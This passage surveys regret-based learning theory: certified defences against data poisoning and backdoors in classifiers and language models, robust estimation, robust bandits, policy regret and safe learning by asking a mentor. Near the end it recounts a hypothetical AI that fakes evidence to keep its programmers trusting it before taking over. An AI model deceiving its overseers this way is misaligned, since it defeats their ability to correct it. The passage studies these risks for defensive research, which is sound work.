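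The resulting certificate is approximate for two reasons. It bounds loss on the training data, so the clean data set must be large enough for training and test loss to be close. The filter also discards some outliers among the clean examples, so these must have little effect on the classifier. Separately, the loss must be convex, meaning that averaging two sets of parameters never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Standard gradient methods then have low regret, and training reliably finds the minimum, but neither is guaranteed for a neural network.

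Steinhardt and colleagues first tried an idealised defence, whose filter uses class centres computed from clean data alone. They tested it on handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and on photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), with poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean ones. The strongest attack they ran produced a test error of 4%. The certified upper limits on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, so an untried attack might push the error somewhat above 4%. On IMDB film reviews the attack was far more effective, raising test error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data.

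A real defender seldom has a guaranteed clean set to build the filter from. When the filter's class centres came from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and so change which examples passed. With 30% poison, test error then reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. Most of the protection in the idealised experiments therefore came from using a filter that the attacker could not influence.

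### Certificates for language models

A language model's loss isn't convex, and recent work on certifying language models uses a different approach. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A changed training example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no attacker who changes k examples can alter the result.

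This argument requires neither convexity nor clean data. It allows the attacker to know the model's design, the data and the order of training, and assumes that a single bad example gives complete control of one model. The attacker's only limit is the number of examples they can change.

Voting is harder to apply to text because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early change affects everything after it. Many changes are also harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where no attack within the limit changes the output, from validity, where no such attack produces a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models give 50 votes to one token, 40 to another and 10 to a harmful third. An attacker can tie the two leading tokens by changing five votes, but must change at least 24 to put the harmful token ahead. An algorithm that computes this minimum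 can certify validity even when the margin between the two leading tokens is too small to certify stability.

With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's calls to software tools remain valid when an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. Backdoor attacks make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. In practical tests, dividing the data and voting cut the success rate of these attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

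The ensemble adds delay when it is used, because every model in it has to run. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The 0.5% figure is much lower than the 30% in the 2017 experiments, but the 30% figure relied on a linear classifier and a filter built from clean data.

### Estimating a mean from corrupted data

Researchers have also used regret to analyse a problem without repeated decisions. An adversary inspects n data points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. A statistician must use the altered data to estimate the mean of the distribution that produced the original points, knowing that its variance is at most σ² in every direction.

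Discarding points that lie far from the rest works poorly when each point consists of many numbers. With 10,000 numbers per point, each of variance 1, a typical clean point is about 100 units from the mean. If the adversary puts 1% of the points at a distance of 100, all in the same direction, none is unusually far from the mean, but together they shift the mean by 1. They also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. The adversary could keep the added variance near 1 only by placing the points within about 10 units of the mean, where they would shift it by only 0.1. If a fraction ε of the points are bad and they add no more than about σ² to the variance in any direction, they can shift the mean by only about σ√ε.

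The algorithm of Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, looks for such directions and gradually removes the excess variance:

1. Give all points equal weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and find a direction in which the weighted variance is close to its largest.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
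4. Reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score.
5. Adjust the weights so that none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n), which stops the algorithm from relying on a few points.
6. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the mean from the round with the smallest largest variance.

This is a form of no-regret learning in which the data points are the experts and the scores are their losses. The comparison class includes the strategy of spreading all the weight evenly over the good points. If no score exceeds ρ, the regret bound after T rounds is

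average weighted score ≤ 1.5 × average score of the good points + 10ερ/T.

The weighted score in a round is the variance in the chosen direction. Good points have low variance in every direction, so their scores stay low, except for an error that arises because the scores are measured from a mean that bad points may have moved. Hopkins and colleagues bound this error by a fraction of the largest variance plus a constant. So in some round the largest variance is at most 60 times the bound on the good points' variance. That round's mean is within a constant times σ√ε of the true mean, which is the best possible error up to the constant. Their theorem holds for ε up to 1/10 and requires somewhat more than d/ε data points, where d is the number of measurements per point.

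The real adversary acts only once, before the algorithm starts. As Hopkins and colleagues observe, the algorithm then plays both sides of the online game, choosing both the weights and the direction in which those weights perform worst. Earlier analyses of similar filters, including one by Steinhardt, needed specially constructed measures of progress, which the standard regret bound replaces. The same reweighting also helps when extreme values occur naturally in the data.

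Reducing the largest variance is not a convex problem, so a method that improves the weights step by step might get stuck. In *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) identify a property that prevents this. In several such problems, points can be scored so that whenever the current weights score no worse than the good points, the current solution is within a constant factor of the good points' solution. A learner with low regret against the good points soon nearly meets that condition. In linear regression, the filter they derive reduces the error from order √ε to order ε when ε is small, under stronger assumptions about the clean data.

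Regret bounds require bounded losses, and an adversary can violate this condition with one very large point. Zhu and colleagues either remove such points beforehand or choose step sizes that keep the algorithm safe from them. For estimating a mean, their filter works with any fraction of bad points below one half, which is the limit for any reasonable method. The guarantee weakens as that fraction rises, allowing the largest variance to be 2.8 times the smallest achievable when 10% of the points are corrupted and 30 times when 40% are.

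### Models that are sets of distributions

A limit on the number of false data points doesn't suit a robot that works among people. The robot may be able to predict its own movements with fixed probabilities, but people adapt to it in ways it cannot predict. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the learner a list of models, each of which assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions (a set that contains all mixtures of its members) over what happens next. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set for the learner's action and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but at least one model on the list must allow all of its choices.

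Regret is also defined differently here, as the highest reward that any action guarantees under the true model, whichever permitted distributions occur, minus the reward the learner actually gets. Suppose a model fixes slot machine B's average payout at 0.5 and allows machine A's to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The best guaranteed reward is 0.5, from B. If A pays 0.9 on average, a learner who always plays B has no regret against this model, although it earns 0.4 less per round than it would from A. If the list also contains a model under which A pays at least 0.8, that model is true as well, and a learner with low regret against every true model must earn nearly 0.8.

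Appel and Kosoy chose this easier standard because, in some tasks with several steps, the unavoidable regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. They obtain regret of order √T against the guaranteed reward, ignoring logarithmic factors, both for a family of linear problems and for repeated tasks with finitely many states and actions. The best previous bound for the repeated tasks grew as T^(2/3).

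Their learner makes its predictions with a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor, who profits if the model is true and the market's odds are far from anything the model allows. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model's bettor therefore can't keep winning, because it would end up with more than the total wealth. This limits the market's total error. With N models, the limit grows only as ln N, as Hedge's would under log loss.

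This learner is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case with a polynomial-time algorithm, again with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In this case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, reward is linear, and each model is a set of linear equations that restrict the average outcome of each action.

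In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible and plays the action with the best worst case within that region. It repeats the action for n rounds, averages the outcomes to reduce noise, and enlarges the region if the average falls outside. Each enlargement may follow n rounds of poor reward, but few enlargements are needed. Noise adds about 1/√n to the regret in each of the other rounds. Total regret over T rounds is thus of order n + T/√n, and setting n to T^(2/3) brings it to order T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

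Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slight generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them unless P = NP. They wanted efficient methods because a learner can rarely contain a complete model of a world that includes other learners as complex as itself. They see this as one obstacle to building AI systems that reliably pursue their users' goals.

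## Where the guarantee says little: poor benchmarks, reacting environments and irreversible mistakes

A learner can have no regret and still be wrong half the time. Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, gives an example in *Should Have Known Better* (2026). In each round, one player thinks of red or blue, and the other scores a point for guessing the colour. If the colours follow no pattern, the guesser gets about half right. Someone who knew the whole sequence could get every one right, but regret compares the guesser with someone who knows it and must name the same colour every time. If red and blue come up equally often, that person also gets half right, so a guesser who tosses a coin has an expected regret of zero.

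### When the best expert is poor

Recht finds it confusing to compare a real player who can change colours but lacks information with an imaginary one who has the information but must stick to one colour. He thinks the comparison makes more sense for two slot machines with fixed average payouts, where even a gambler who knew both averages could do no better than always playing the better machine. A trial of two medical treatments is similar, since regret counts the patients who receive the worse treatment and the risk of choosing the wrong one at the end. In both cases, however, the benchmark is good because the rounds are alike, which is a distributional assumption.

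Recht's complaint extends to forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) treats prediction as a game against nature, in which the forecaster chooses each prediction to correct past errors. A simple rule of this kind forecasts a 100% chance of rain if there have been more rainy days so far than the forecasts implied, and 0% otherwise. The sum of the forecasts then stays within one of the number of rainy days, whatever the weather. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, every forecast is wrong.

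Calibration is a stricter test. It requires rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability. On the same alternating rainy and dry days, a forecaster who always said 50% would pass this test without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

Recht doubts in *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) that regret against an adversary is a useful concept on its own, but values it as a tool for proving other results. One such result concerns learning from independent examples drawn from the same distribution. The rule a learner uses in round t depends only on earlier examples, so its expected loss on example t is the same as on fresh data. Averaging over the rounds shows that a rule drawn at random from those the learner used has an expected loss on fresh data that exceeds the best fixed rule's by at most the average regret. With 16 rules and 1,000 examples,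 the gap is at most 0.037. Recht's other examples are optimisation with noisy data and the use of low regret to reach equilibrium in games, which underlies modern poker programs.

An obvious remedy for a poor benchmark is a longer list of experts. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2014 essay objected that without any assumptions, the list would have to contain every possible predictor. For T yes-or-no events there are 2^T of them, one for each sequence of answers. One of these is always perfect, so the benchmark could not be better, but the Hedge bound on average regret becomes

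√(ln(2^T) / 2T) = √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59.

This permits more mistakes than tossing a coin would produce, and it does not improve with time. The commenter concluded that the method only moves the assumptions into the choice of models, much as a Bayesian puts them into the prior.

Steinhardt agreed that progress generally requires assumptions about structure. His claim was about a fixed number of advisers, and he accepted that nobody could compete with "super-people" who combine bets from different advisers in different rounds. He still found the bound remarkable, because it requires only that a model predict well, not that it be true.

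Unequal starting weights can also supply structure. Under Steinhardt's scheme for computer programs, the average regret against a program of k bits is at most √(k ln 4 / T). A sequence with no pattern needs a program of about T bits, which gives a useless bound of 1.18. If a program of T/100 bits can produce the sequence, the bound is 0.12. So the learner does well if the world is simple by the standard built into the weights.

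The benchmark can also allow for change. For example, it could include every way of following 16 experts over 1,000 rounds with at most five switches between them. There are about 10^20 such sequences, but the regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm. The bound is 152, compared with 37 when the benchmark is the best single expert. The learner can avoid listing the sequences by using Fixed Share, which runs the usual Hedge update and then redistributes a small part of each expert's weight among the others. This lets an expert that has done badly for a long time regain weight quickly if it starts doing well. If the number of switches is unlimited, the objection about 2^T predictors applies again.

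### When losses have no limit

The bounds so far assume losses between 0 and 1. If losses can reach B, the learner can divide them all by B, run Hedge and multiply the result by B, which gives

regret ≤ B √(T ln n / 2).

The number of rounds needed to bring average regret below a given level grows with B². With 16 experts, bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes 139 rounds if B is 1 and about 1.4 million if B is 100, even if losses above 1 are extremely rare.

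The learner also has to know B in advance. If it tunes Hedge for 1,000 rounds and losses of at most 1, and one expert then has a single loss of 1,000, that expert's weight falls by a factor of e^149. The weight could not recover within the game even if the expert lost nothing in every remaining round while the others lost 1 each time. If losses have no limit, no method can guarantee a limit on its regret. With two experts, the learner must put at least half its weight on one of them, and the adversary can give that expert an arbitrarily large loss.

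Large losses do less harm if they come from a stable distribution with a bounded average, because the learner can still try every option and estimate its average loss. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a harder case in which a single attempt may have an infinite expected loss. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either abstains, receiving a reward of 0 and learning nothing, or follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

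A learner must be cautious in this setting. If situations come from a distribution whose average distance from the familiar one is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard methods do act in the first round, because they start by trying each option once.

But caution is not always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation lies at distance 1,000 and L is 1. The policy may earn 1 everywhere, or it may earn 1 minus the distance, which is −999. The learner has no safe way to discover which case it is in. If it always abstains, it gives up 1,000 in the first case, and if it acts even once, it loses 999 in the second.

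Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the evidence has not yet shown that acting is harmful. The region is larger in longer games. Average regret tends to zero if situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. The learner therefore doesn't need a limit on losses, but it does need a safe option, gradual change and a distributional assumption.

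### When the environment reacts

If another player reacts to the learner's choices, a comparison based on the losses that actually occurred can favour the wrong behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move.

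| Learner's play over 100 rounds | Learner's points | Best fixed move against the opponent's actual moves | Ordinary regret | Best fixed move if the opponent reacts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The defector gets 5 points once and then 1 point in each of the other 99 rounds. Against the opponent's actual moves, which are nearly all defections, no other choice of moves would have scored higher, so the defector's regret is zero. But steady cooperation would have earned almost 2 points more per round. The cooperator has high regret because regret is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have gone on cooperating with someone who always defects.

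Every no-regret learner has this problem. In any round, defecting scores at least 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so regret against "always defect" is at least the number of rounds in which the learner cooperates. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in nearly every round of a long game. *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) reports that earlier expert algorithms settled into mutual defection, and presents one that accounts for long-term effects and can bring about cooperation.

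Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed measuring policy regret instead. Let the loss in round t depend on all of the learner's moves so far, x₁ to x_t. Then

policy regret = Σ ℓ_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min_y Σ ℓ_t(y, …, y).

The last term is the total loss from playing the best fixed move y in every round, with the environment reacting to y throughout. Ordinary regret instead uses ℓ_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y), which changes only the current move to y and keeps the environment reacting to the learner's actual earlier moves. Arora and his colleagues point out that a learner can reduce ordinary regret by making the alternatives look worse. The shortfall in the table is policy regret.

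No method can keep policy regret small against every environment. Suppose the environment picks one of the learner's likely first moves. If the learner makes that move, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it suffers no loss. Later moves don't affect the losses, so ordinary regret is zero. But if the learner makes that first move with probability 1/2, its expected policy regret is about half the number of rounds.

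The prospects are better if the environment reacts only to the last m moves. Arora and his colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. The learner repeats one move throughout a block and then updates once, using the block's average loss. Only the first m rounds of each block still depend on earlier blocks. If the original method has regret R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

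τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the loss from changing moves but leave fewer chances to learn. If R grows as the square root of J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). Tit-for-tat remembers one move. If a standard method that sees only its own payoff plays a million rounds against it in blocks of 75, the bound allows the method to earn about 0.2 points per round less than steady cooperation would, while constant defection earns almost 2 points less.

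The learner sometimes has to choose which kind of regret to minimise. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe a game in which playing the same move three times in a row earns ½. Switching after two identical moves earns 1, but the round after any switch earns nothing. Never switching earns ½ per round, which is the best long-run result. Its ordinary regret is also ½ per round, because, with the previous moves held fixed, switching would have earned 1. Any player with low ordinary regret earns almost nothing in this game.

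The conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret methods, whose choices shift only slightly if a few recent moves change. Hedge is stable, so two Hedge players have low regret of both kinds. Tit-for-tat is unstable because one changed move reverses its reply. Low policy regret still does not guarantee a good outcome. Two Hedge players in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, and neither would gain by cooperating steadily, because the other would keep defecting.

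*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) develops another measure for opponents whose strategies depend on the history of play. In its experiments, minimising this measure could lead to more cooperation and higher payoffs in games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone.

### When mistakes are permanent

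A simple model of ruin is an environment in which the first action determines every later reward. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and another to a reward of 0 forever. A learner that starts with the second action loses 999 points over 1,000 rounds. But after that first round every action earns the same, so ordinary regret stops growing. Experimenting can't protect the learner either, because it can only find out which action is ruinous by trying one.

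Yudkowsky raised a problem of this kind in the comments on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He imagined a self-improving AI that maximises smiles, at first by making people happy, so its programmers conclude that it is safe. Once it is clever enough, it fakes evidence to keep them believing this, and when it has nanotechnology it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky doubted that Steinhardt's favourite algorithm could handle this. The algorithm weights experts by their past losses, and until the AI's behaviour changes, an expert that trusts the AI has as good a record as one that sees the danger.

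Steinhardt thought this a poor test of a statistical method, because any answer would rely heavily on loose argument. He also expected that an AI with roughly human abilities would cope with changes of context, but another commenter replied that humans often fail to. Steinhardt still sketched an answer in which the AI has an extra action called "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty, say 0.001. The AI would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain, and the penalty would eventually encourage it to act on its own. Steinhardt admitted that this needs some way of limiting how much regret the other actions could cause. Yudkowsky's rough proposal also had the AI ask its programmers when it was unsure what they wanted and the answer was worth the trouble.

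Steinhardt conceded that nobody can guarantee anything without assumptions, because "moving any speck of dust might cause the universe to explode". Assuming that a computer program of limited length determines the consequences of actions would not help much. For every such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the present decision and then imposes an enormous penalty for it. A Bayesian gives the second program a low prior probability, which in Steinhardt's view ignores the problem rather than solving it. He considered it an important open question which assumptions would justify confidence about such actions.

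*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a precise goal for learning when mistakes can be irreversible. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole game. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's. As the game gets longer, total regret must tend to zero, and so must the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help. Low average regret per round is not enough, because an extra risk of 0.1% per round means a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

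The central assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two. This assumption is not enough in general to prevent catastrophe. An adversary can divide the situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one region doesn't help in the next. If there are far more regions than questions the learner can ask, it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but if there are also far more rounds than regions, the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor.

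The theorem therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. A weaker condition on the class is enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the situations too heavily on a few points.

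The algorithm runs Hedge over a list of policies that approximates the class, and updates the weights by asking the mentor in randomly chosen rounds. Before acting, it also looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering, and asks for help if it finds none. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do. Together they make both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help approach zero as the game gets longer.

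Avoiding catastrophe is easy for a system that does nothing useful, so the paper left open whether a learner could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions. Regret is measured against a mentor who starts in the same situation but whose later situations depend on the mentor's own actions, so a learner that ruins its own situation has high regret. The proof divides regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations reached. Average regret again tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help.

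The bounds can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bounds on average regret and on the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds this is 3% when n is 1 but 53% when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. The guarantee also requires that the learner see everything relevant about its situation, and it is weak if the mentor is poor.

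In Yudkowsky's example, an AI running the algorithm would ask for help when it acquired nanotechnology if its similarity measure classed the new power as unfamiliar. The answer would protect people only if the mentor understood the danger. The theorem does not cover an AI that has learned to fake evidence, because it is no longer following the algorithm.
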